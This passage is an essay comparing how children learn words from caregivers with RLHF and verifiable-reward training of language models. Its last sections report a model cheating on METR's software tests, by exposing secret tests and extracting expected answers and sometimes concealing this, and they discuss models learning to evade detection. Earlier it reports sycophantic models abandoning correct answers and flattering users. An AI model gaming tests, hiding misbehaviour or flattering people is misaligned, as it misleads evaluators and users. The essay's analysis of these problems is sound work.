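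But people learn about uranium after they have learned about many other things at first hand. A woman who reads that uranium is a heavy metal has already lifted metal objects, such as frying pans. If the next page says that a lump of uranium would float in the bath, she has a reason to doubt it that didn't come from a book. A model that has learned only from text can check the claim only against other testimony, much of which says that heavy metals sink. This check is useful, but it tends to catch mistakes that few writers make and miss those that most writers make. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the models' complete dependence on people is a "substantial difference" from the biological case.

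Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the comparison with testimony more thoroughly. They hold that words mean something on a given occasion only because the speaker intends them to, and that models have no such intentions. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is and thinks she means the sports equipment. Hattangadi and Schoubye think she said something false, because she meant the animal, even though her listeners understood her to be saying something true.

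Sometimes a speaker borrows another person's meaning. If Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and passes it on without knowing which kind of bat, her word "bat" means whatever that person meant by it. But Hattangadi and Schoubye think that this is rare for ambiguous words, and that speakers normally have to mean one thing or the other.

Their example raises a difficulty for RLHF. If a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window", one rater may picture an animal and another a cricket bat, so they will check different claims. If both approve, we still can't tell which claim the model made. A defender of the models can answer that such a sentence seldom appears without context, and that a question about cricket usually settles which bat is meant. Hattangadi and Schoubye allow that a model's answer may borrow some of its meaning from a user's prompt. But they argue that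 even unambiguous words depend on speakers' intentions, because the same marks on a page could have belonged to countless other languages. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a model's training history determines which of these languages it uses, as a history of use determines what a monkey's call means.

The approval-versus-truth objection says that a model's words depend on what people endorse. If Hattangadi and Schoubye are right that those words mean nothing, this helps the objector less than one might expect, because meaningless words are not about approval either. Only the raters' own readings of the words would be true or false.

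### Passing on information and finding it out

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, and two colleagues argue that language models, like writing, printing and libraries, pass on what people have already found out. Children use such sources too, but they also find things out for themselves by looking, trying things and changing their minds about what causes what. On this view, a rater's approval can improve what a model passes on without making the model any better at finding out what is true.

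One of their tests asked for a new use of a familiar object. Someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children were generally good at choosing such objects, while the language models of the time went wrong more often. Those models are now several generations old, and the article's full title includes the word "yet", which allows that later models might do better. The test also measures inventiveness, so a model could fail it even if its words were firmly connected to things in the world, or pass it because it had read about somebody tracing a teapot.

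The stronger part of the argument doesn't depend on how models score. A girl who believes that whales are fish may see one come up for air, which would give her a reason to doubt it. An encyclopaedia with the same error has no contact with whales, so the error will stay until somebody changes it.

But passing on information and finding out the truth are not mutually exclusive. "Whales are mammals" is true in an encyclopaedia, even though its writers didn't discover it. Children also get much of what they know from other people, including nearly everything they know about words. The experiments on trust showed that three-year-olds could keep looking under the wrong cup because someone had told them to. So the contrast doesn't show that a model's statements lack truth conditions, only that a model which just passes on information depends on other people, including raters, to notice when that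 information has become false.

### Praise as a message

Suppose a mother says "good!" each time her son puts a toy into a box. If he only wanted as much praise as possible, he would keep taking the toys out and putting them back in. Most children see that she wants a tidy room. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2017) argue that people learn better from praise and blame when they treat them as information about which actions are good than when they treat them as rewards to maximise. To use praise and blame as information, a learner has to work out what the other person is trying to teach.

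A child who takes praise as information can ask whether it is correct. For example, the girl with the picture book might wonder how much her father knows about fish. She could not doubt his "yes" in this way if it were only a reward to her.

RLHF seems to fall on the other side of this contrast, since its last step adjusts the model to earn higher scores. But the step before it does treat raters' choices as evidence. Developers commonly assume that raters choose somewhat unreliably between two answers, and that the chance of their preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends on how much higher the reward model scores *a*. If *d* is the difference between the two scores, the usual formula is

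chance of preferring *a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

The chance is one half when *d* is 0 and about 73 per cent when *d* is 1. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth. A reward model fitted only to that pair scores the falsehood about one point higher than the truth and treats the other 27 choices as noise.

RLHF therefore allows for errors in individual clicks, but it uses the choices only to estimate what raters generally prefer. A person who saw the same 100 choices might ask whether the confident tone had misled the majority. The formula can't answer this question, because a mistake that most raters make looks the same in the data as a preference that most raters have. In the last step, the model usually doesn't receive the score as input. The training program only uses the score to adjust the model, so during training the model never processes it as a remark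 that somebody has made.

Children sometimes seek approval as a reward, so the contrast with models is less clean than Ho and colleagues' argument may suggest. Skinner's child repeats a remark because it once delighted the family, and the German children who agreed aloud with answers they rejected when they pointed silently were also partly seeking approval. Models can also treat approval in a conversation as a message. If a user writes "good, but you forgot the whale's lungs", the model can use that information to rewrite its answer. The difference that Ho and colleagues identify is therefore between approval used as a message and approval used as a reward. RLHF relies on the second use, which leaves no room for doubt about the approver.

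### Who decides what is rewarding

Steven Byrnes, who writes about brains and AI safety on the discussion forum LessWrong, has objected to the idea that parents train their children in this sense. In reinforcement learning, the environment supplies what the learner observes, and the reward function determines which behaviour the training strengthens. Developers choose a model's reward function, but parents can't choose a child's. They can smile at her, give her a biscuit or take away a toy. How rewarding any of this is depends on her own brain, which also makes it rewarding to eat, get warm and find out what is behind a door.

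On this view, a father's "yes, a fish" is part of the child's environment, like the picture and the whale. She hears it, and it may or may not please her. In RLHF, by contrast, the raters' approval, as generalised by the reward model, is itself the reward.

One reply is that parents control nearly everything in a small child's environment, including most of what pleases her. The more serious reply is that what the reward function responds to matters more than who set it. If a child's brain found only smiles rewarding, she would have just as much trouble learning to tell mistaken parents the truth, even though no parent had designed her brain. And a developer can set a reward function that depends on whether a program works, not on approval.

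The forum argument still adds something to the comparison once these two points are separated. In the invented calculation about a caregiver who misnames ten animals, a learner did better by saying what was true when practical success was worth more to her than approval. Children get hungry and curious whatever their parents approve of, so practical success is worth something to them from the start, whereas RLHF on its own gives it no value.

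### Caregivers and raters on the four questions

The four questions about what a learner has besides approval now have fuller answers.

| Question | Caregiver and child | Rater and model in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Does the approver respond to how things are? | Usually; he can see the thing, though he may misjudge what it is | Sometimes; she has the text, her own knowledge and whatever she looks up |
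| Does the learner perceive the thing? | Yes, for most first words | Not from text; some models receive images |
| Does using the word have results that approval does not decide? | Often; she gets the juice or she doesn't | No; the result is a score |
| Can the learner treat approval as evidence and discount it? | To some extent, and better from about four | The training has no step for this |

Raters can do better than parents on the first question. Developers can hire a marine biologist and give her an hour to check an answer about whales, and she will know more than the father with the picture book. A parent has the advantage of approving words in more varied situations, such as at the table, in the street and at the zoo, where the child can see what the words refer to.

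On the second question, cameras alone would not close the gap. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine millions of people fitted at birth with implants that record everything they see, hear and do, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The model's data would include a huge number of encounters with whales, all of them other people's. They conclude that sensory data isn't enough to make the model's states about whales, and that what training selects for matters more. For the objection about approval, this means that a picture helps a model resist a mistaken rater only if something in its training rewards it for relying on the picture.

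Robots suggest how training could do this. A language model that only sends commands to a robot's separate controller learns nothing from whether the robot drops a cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that in newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, training connects camera input with the robot's actions and whether they succeed. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, objected in a comment under the post that humans still judge the success. That is true when people reward a robotic hand for appearing to grasp a ball. But people can decide what counts as success without judging whether it has happened. If an engineer wants a cup on a shelf, for example, a scale under the shelf can register the cup's weight whether or not she approves.

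Davidson's triangle requires a learner and a teacher who respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. It helps show what is missing when a rater compares two texts, such as two answers to "Is a whale a fish?", and prefers one.

- The rater responds to the model, since she reads what it wrote.
- The rater's connection with whales runs through what she has seen or read before, as there is no whale in the room.
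- The model's connection with whales runs through other people's sentences.
- The model responds to the rater only through a later adjustment, which mixes her choice with those of many other people.

Davidson suggests that people respond to the nearest cause they share. For the rater and the model, that is the text on the screen, so their shared object would be a pair of paragraphs rather than what they describe. The side of Davidson's triangle between model and rater is also weak. A child can watch her teacher look at the table and come to expect a table when he says the word. A model in RLHF has no teacher to watch, and the feedback doesn't show that this rater preferred this answer because of the lungs.

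The triangle is more complete for some tasks. If a user asks for a summary of an article that mentions a whale, the rater and the model both have the article, and the rater can reject a summary that leaves the whale out. If the task involves a photograph of a whale, both respond to the same image, which the whale helped cause. A conversation about the photograph also partly restores the side of the triangle between the two speakers, because the user can write "look at the tail" and the model can change its answer.

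A changed answer means one thing if evidence, such as an animal's tail, prompted it and another if the user's disapproval did. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) challenged assistants' correct answers without giving them any new evidence. The assistants often apologised and gave up the right answer. A child may also give in when her father sounds cross, but the children who had watched three women choose the short line later built their bridges with the long one.

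## 2025 and 2026: models trained on caregiver responses and on checked results

Children and large language models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what feedback contributes to either. Several research groups have therefore built small models and rewarded them for getting the kinds of response that caregivers give. Most of these models learned from an amount of text closer to what a child hears. Developers have also begun to train large models on rewards that don't depend on anyone's approval of an answer.

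### Recorded parents in place of raters

The September 2026 study *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* follows the steps of RLHF but replaces the raters with caregivers. The researchers used CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and caregivers. They first trained small models on up to 10 million words of only the caregivers' speech. They then fitted reward models to how caregivers replied to children, and used these to train the small models further.

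They compared rewards based on four features of a reply:

- Communicative feedback: an acknowledgement such as "okay" counts in favour of what the child said, and a request for clarification such as "what?" counts against it.
- Structural alignment: the caregiver reuses the grammatical pattern of the child's words, as when "I eat" gets the reply "Mommy eats too".
- Semantic contingency: the reply is close in meaning to what the child said.
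- Affective feedback: the reply is warm.

The table gives the estimated change in the probability that a model's utterance was grammatical, compared with the same model before this extra training. It lists the two kinds of communicative feedback separately.

| Reward | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Clarification requests | +0.050 | +0.031 |
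| Acknowledgements | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Warm affect | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |

The effect of acknowledgements was too small to distinguish from chance. Structural alignment helped most. It can work even when caregivers don't intend to teach, because fluent speakers are more likely to reuse a well-formed phrase than a faulty one. Closeness in meaning may have done harm because parents often correct a child's sentence while keeping its meaning, as Adam's mother did with "did he took". Her reply is close in meaning to what he said, so the reward model learns to favour the faulty sentence.

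Warmth, the closest thing here to ordinary approval, made the models slightly less grammatical. This fits Brown and Hanlon's finding that parents don't base their approval of a sentence on its grammar.

None of the four rewards consistently improved the models' scores on standard grammar benchmarks, which test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one. An artificial reward fitted to the benchmark sentences did raise the scores, so the method can teach grammar in principle. Caregivers' replies changed what the models produced without clearly teaching them a rule they could apply elsewhere.

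The experiment is even less informative about truth. After training for structural alignment, one model produced "so that is a duck" and "he is a turtle", which the researchers counted as successes because they are grammatical. The model generated both from a beginning-of-sentence marker, so there was no actual animal that the sentences could describe correctly or incorrectly.

The parents in the recordings did often respond to things in the room, but a reward model that receives only the child's words has no information about those things. Suppose children use "orange juice" correctly nine times out of ten, and parents approve every correct use and reject every incorrect one. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the reward model's best estimate is 0.9 every time, even when the glass contains apple juice. More recordings would only make that estimate more precise. So even if parents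 never approved a falsehood, the reward model would give true and false remarks the same score when they used the same words.

### Large models in place of parents

A transcript can't respond to what a new learner says, so in *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), Xu, Ralston and colleagues used Google's Gemini as the parent. They trained a very small model on about 725,000 words that parents had said to infants up to a year old. Gemini then held 25-turn conversations with it, each about one of some 200 invented play scenes, such as a bin of fabric squares, water beads and plastic spoons. After each turn, Gemini also played a teacher and scored the small model's last remark from 0 to 100 for how easy it was to understand, and this score was the model's reward.

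The scores rose during training, and the model's output became more like the speech of 20-month-olds. But its results on tests of grammar and word meaning didn't consistently improve. On a test of endings for made-up words, such as the plural of "wug", it got 5 out of 11 right before the conversations and 4 afterwards. When it had to pick the odd one out of three words, such as "banana" among "mommy", "banana" and "baby", its accuracy went from 51 to 52 per cent.

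Because Gemini's score was both the reward and the measure of success, the rise shows only that the model got better at earning that score. As a check, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 score 125 of the remarks, and its scores correlated moderately with Gemini's (0.57). Gemini's instructions reserved high scores for remarks that directly expressed a specific request. A model could therefore score well by asking for a red spoon when there was no spoon, and its score would not drop if the parent handed over a blue one. Xu and colleagues point out that a real child usually wants to be understood because she wants something else, such as water.

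In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) used a larger model as a teacher to rate a small model's stories for readability, coherence and creativity. The small model had first learned from 90 million words of text. After a million words of this interaction, it got better ratings than a model that had learned from 500 million words without feedback. The ratings again came from the teacher that had supplied the reward, so this result has the same weakness. Scores on most other language tests barely changed in the researchers' most heavily trained model, though its accuracy at tracking what had happened to things in a text rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent.

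The reward also included a bonus for length, and a model with too little earlier training learned to write long stories that the teacher rated near zero. Even a good story that begins "Once upon a time" has few facts to get wrong, and Skinner had already observed that listeners tolerate fiction because they don't act on it. Feedback on coherence may still have discouraged stories that contradict themselves.

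Examples can speed up learning more than ratings alone. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) had an untrained student model and a trained teacher model continue sentences from the same opening words. A reward model estimated how much training a model would normally need to write each continuation. Continuations that were advanced for the student's stage earned higher rewards. The student learned from both its own continuations and the teacher's.

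On one set of common words, the student was halfway to its final level after about 130 training steps, while a model that only learned to predict text needed about 870. The student took about 400 steps with the teacher's examples alone and about 790 with its own attempts alone, so it learned fastest with both. By the end of training, though, the text-prediction model had caught up.

Ma and colleagues count a word as learned when a model can predict where it will appear in a text. The adults in Banigan and Mervis's study showed what a bank was by pushing a coin through its slot, whereas the teacher model could only write another sentence. A student model might learn to expect "bank" after "she put her coins in the" and still be unable to tell a bank from a ball. Ma and colleagues themselves think that learning what words mean, especially concrete nouns, requires a connection with something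 outside language.

### When a listener has to use the words

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that rewards one model, the speaker, for telling another model, the listener, something it can use. The speaker reads a passage and summarises it for the listener, which hasn't seen it. The listener uses the summary to answer a question about the passage, and the speaker's reward depends on how closely the answer matches the correct one.

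Before training any speaker, the researchers deleted or scrambled words in the passages they gave the listener. Its answers got worse as they changed more words, so the reward carried some information about grammar. But speakers with little earlier training soon produced nonsense in all four attempts. Speakers that had already learned a good deal from text got higher rewards, but their grammar didn't improve in any version of the experiment. They raised their rewards partly by making their summaries longer, from about half the length of the passage to more than 70 per cent of it. When the researchers penalised length heavily, the speakers dropped small words such as "the" and "of".

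The speaker can be penalized for falsehoods in this game. If the passage says that a ship sank in May and the summary says June, the listener will get the date wrong. A confident tone won't help, because nobody rates how convincing the summary sounds. However, the speaker only has to match the passage, so if the passage says that whales are fish, "fish" is the correct answer.

*Simulated Language Learning from Communicative Goals and Linguistic Input* (Zhu, Bisk and Neubig, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which the learner had visual input. A speaker model described a photograph, and a listener model tried to pick it out from several others. The speaker gained reward if the listener chose correctly and lost some if the listener chose wrongly or its confidence was too low to choose. Some speakers learned only from this reward, some only by copying captions that people had written,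 and some from both.

Speakers that only copied captions led the listener to the right photograph up to about 60 per cent of the time. When the photographs looked alike, their success rate was 59 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for speakers rewarded for success. But the rewarded speakers used few words and overextended them, applying "horse", "giraffe" and "kite" to things of a similar shape and "pizza" to things with a similar texture. Speakers that only copied captions seldom did this.

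This kind of mistake makes sense if the aim is only to be understood. "Fish" is enough to pick out a whale from photographs of a pizza and a tennis court, so in terms of the earlier calculation about approval and success, a false name succeeds nearly as often as a true one. It would succeed less often if one of the photographs showed a trout. Zhu and colleagues also suspect that the listener made the task easier by accepting words stretched beyond their usual meaning, much as a parent fetches the right toy after hearing the wrong name.

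Practical success therefore doesn't always correct a speaker's use of a word. It reinforces only the distinctions the situation requires, and she may have to learn the others by hearing how people talk. This helps explain why Quine, who wanted the learner to correct her use of "square" against the tile itself, still needed other people to use the word in front of it.

Most of these experiments measure the form of a model's output, such as whether it is grammatical or easy to predict, rather than its truth. Zhu's speakers come closest to being tested for truth, because they can describe a photograph wrongly. But none of the learners can act in a world, and even Zhu's speakers can only produce words and wait for a listener to choose. The experiments therefore can't show whether acting on what it perceives would help a learner resist a mistaken caregiver. Zhu's game could test this if it included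 a caregiver who praises "fish" for whales and a listener who chooses correctly only if the speaker says "whale".

### Rewards that nobody gives

Large models now learn from checked results as well as from text and approval. In training with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The program may run the model's code against tests or compare its numerical answer with the correct one.

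Mathematical proof allows especially strict checking. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written in a formal language. It then generated a hundred million more by trying out steps in a system that accepts only valid ones, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system rejects an invalid proof even if people find it convincing. But people still have to express the original problem in the formal language, and if they do so incorrectly, the system will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

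Silver and Sutton, who specialise in reinforcement learning, contrast two sources of reward. In human prejudgement, an expert decides whether a system's proposal is good before anyone has tried it. A grounded reward depends on what happens when the proposal is tried. If a system gives health advice, for example, an expert could rate the advice, or the reward could depend on the user's sleep and resting heart rate over the following months. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits a system to ideas that its raters can appreciate.

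Physics World reports that Silver, speaking in Heidelberg, compared learning from experience to a baby exploring its world. A baby can find out that cups fall by dropping them, but she can't learn what English speakers call them that way, so the comparison is less apt for learning words.

Many models also receive images, and some can use tools, for instance to run code or operate a computer through its screen and keyboard. Images and tools each change the answers to the four questions about a learner in a different way.

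| Question | Verifiable rewards | Image input | Acting through tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the approver respond to how things are? | The check does, as far as it covers the task | A rater can compare an answer with the picture | A rater can see what an action led to |
| Does the learner perceive the thing? | No | It receives a picture of it | It receives results, such as an error message |
| Does using the word have results that approval does not decide? | Yes, in training | No | Yes, though they may not affect training |
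| Can the learner treat approval as evidence and discount it? | Training favours this if approval and the check conflict | The picture can give it a reason to | It can test what a user tells it |

Image input alone adds least to training because a picture, like the recordings from the imagined implants, helps only if training rewards the model for relying on it. Training would do so if the model had to choose a strip for a bridge and was rewarded only when the strip reached across.

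Tools can bring such results into training. Silver and Sutton explain that models first learned to use tools mostly by copying people's examples, and increasingly learn by running code and observing what happens. Suppose a user says a program works, but it crashes when the model runs it. If the reward depends on repairing the program, a model that believes the user will do worse than one that reads the error message. Training then favours discounting what a person says, which RLHF alone gave the model little reason to do.

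A result in one conversation doesn't necessarily change how a model answers the next user. In 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote that models usually carried little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. A child who opens the garden door and finds no dog can remember this the next day, but a model that fixes its code after an error message may later make the same mistake for another user unless developers train it on what happened.

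### Checks that inherit people's mistakes

An automatic check can be wrong even when everybody involved is honest. Suppose a program fails on one input in a hundred. If the developer tests it on 20 inputs chosen at random, it will pass all of them about 82 per cent of the time:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs would still pass 100 random tests about 37 per cent of the time. More tests make this less likely, but they may all miss a type of input that the developer never thought of, just as a group of raters may share a blind spot. One advantage of tests over raters is that a friendly explanation added to the program won't improve its score.

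Other checks compare an answer with a key. If the person who wrote the key thought that whales are fish, a model will be rewarded for agreeing. That person approved the answer in advance, even though no one sees the model's response. Silver and Sutton make the same point with a thought experiment. A system that had learned from the experts of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one that had learned from those of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond such views by testing predictions against the world, and a system that only matches expert answers would have no comparable way to do so.

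Whether the objection about approval applies therefore depends on whether the check tests an answer against the thing it is about. Running a program tests what the program does, whereas an answer key about whales records what its writer believed about them. Developers can arrange the first kind of check more easily for code and mathematics than for history or advice about a friendship. A model might learn to rely on evidence in one field and do the same in another, but success at programming doesn't show that it will.

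Silver and Sutton's distinction also becomes less clear when the consequences are people's reactions. They contrast an expert who judges a cake from its recipe with a user who reports whether the cake tasted good. The user's report is good evidence because whether she enjoyed the cake is largely for her to judge. But their list of possible grounded rewards also includes "likes", alongside energy consumption and exam results. Likes are consequences of an answer, but they can also simply be approval. OpenAI found in 2025 that a reward based on users' thumbs-up helped make its model flatter them.

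A user's approval can therefore be evidence about different things. If she says "I enjoyed the cake", that is evidence about the cake's effect on her. If she says "Good answer" when told whether whales have gills, that is evidence about whales only if she knows something about them. Asking for her reaction after she has acted on an answer helps only if a false answer could have made the action go badly. If she just repeats a false answer at dinner and everyone nods, she may still praise it.

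Silver and Sutton suggest letting users choose the goal while measurements guide the learning. If a user wants to get fitter, the system might build a reward from her heart rate, sleep and steps, and gradually adjust how it combines them based on her satisfaction. The measurements play the same part as the scale under the engineer's shelf. But the user's feedback remains the top-level goal. If she is happiest when the system leaves out her worst nights, the adjustments could make the combined measure less accurate.

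### Passing a check without doing the task

Even a check that depends on the right thing may leave a way to pass without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, described its attempt to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time, not how long the model itself can run.

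METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. It defined cheating as trying to improve the score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one case, the model's early submissions included hidden code that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

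The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. When it counted them as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it left them out, the estimate rose to 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks no longer had any data. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, and it didn't think the model was far ahead of the other best models.

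OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says it didn't change any of its own conclusions as a result. A company has little reason to want a finding of cheating published, so OpenAI's right of approval hardly makes the finding less credible.

The children in Buffalo couldn't have cheated this way, because a short strip doesn't reach across a river however they describe it. Passing a software test is also a real result, but the developer cares about it only as a sign that the program works, and the model found ways to pass without making the program work. Practical success frees a learner from depending on approval only to the extent that the result she gets is the one that matters, such as the juice in her cup.

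METR was measuring the model, not training it, so its results don't show which rewards had produced the cheating. They also don't show directly that the model's statements were false. An answer copied from hidden source code may be correct, but the model makes a false claim if it presents that answer as its own solution, and METR did note that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Still, if developers had used the same scores as rewards without spotting the cheating, training would have made cheating more likely.

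An obvious remedy is for people to look for cheating and penalise it, which makes the reward depend on their judgement again. If they penalise only the cheating they notice, a model that cheats undetected will earn the same reward as one that never cheats. METR was partly reassured that this model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and said it might worry more if later models showed much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It also praised OpenAI for not training the model on how its written reasoning looked, because such training would have pushed the model to hide its intentions.
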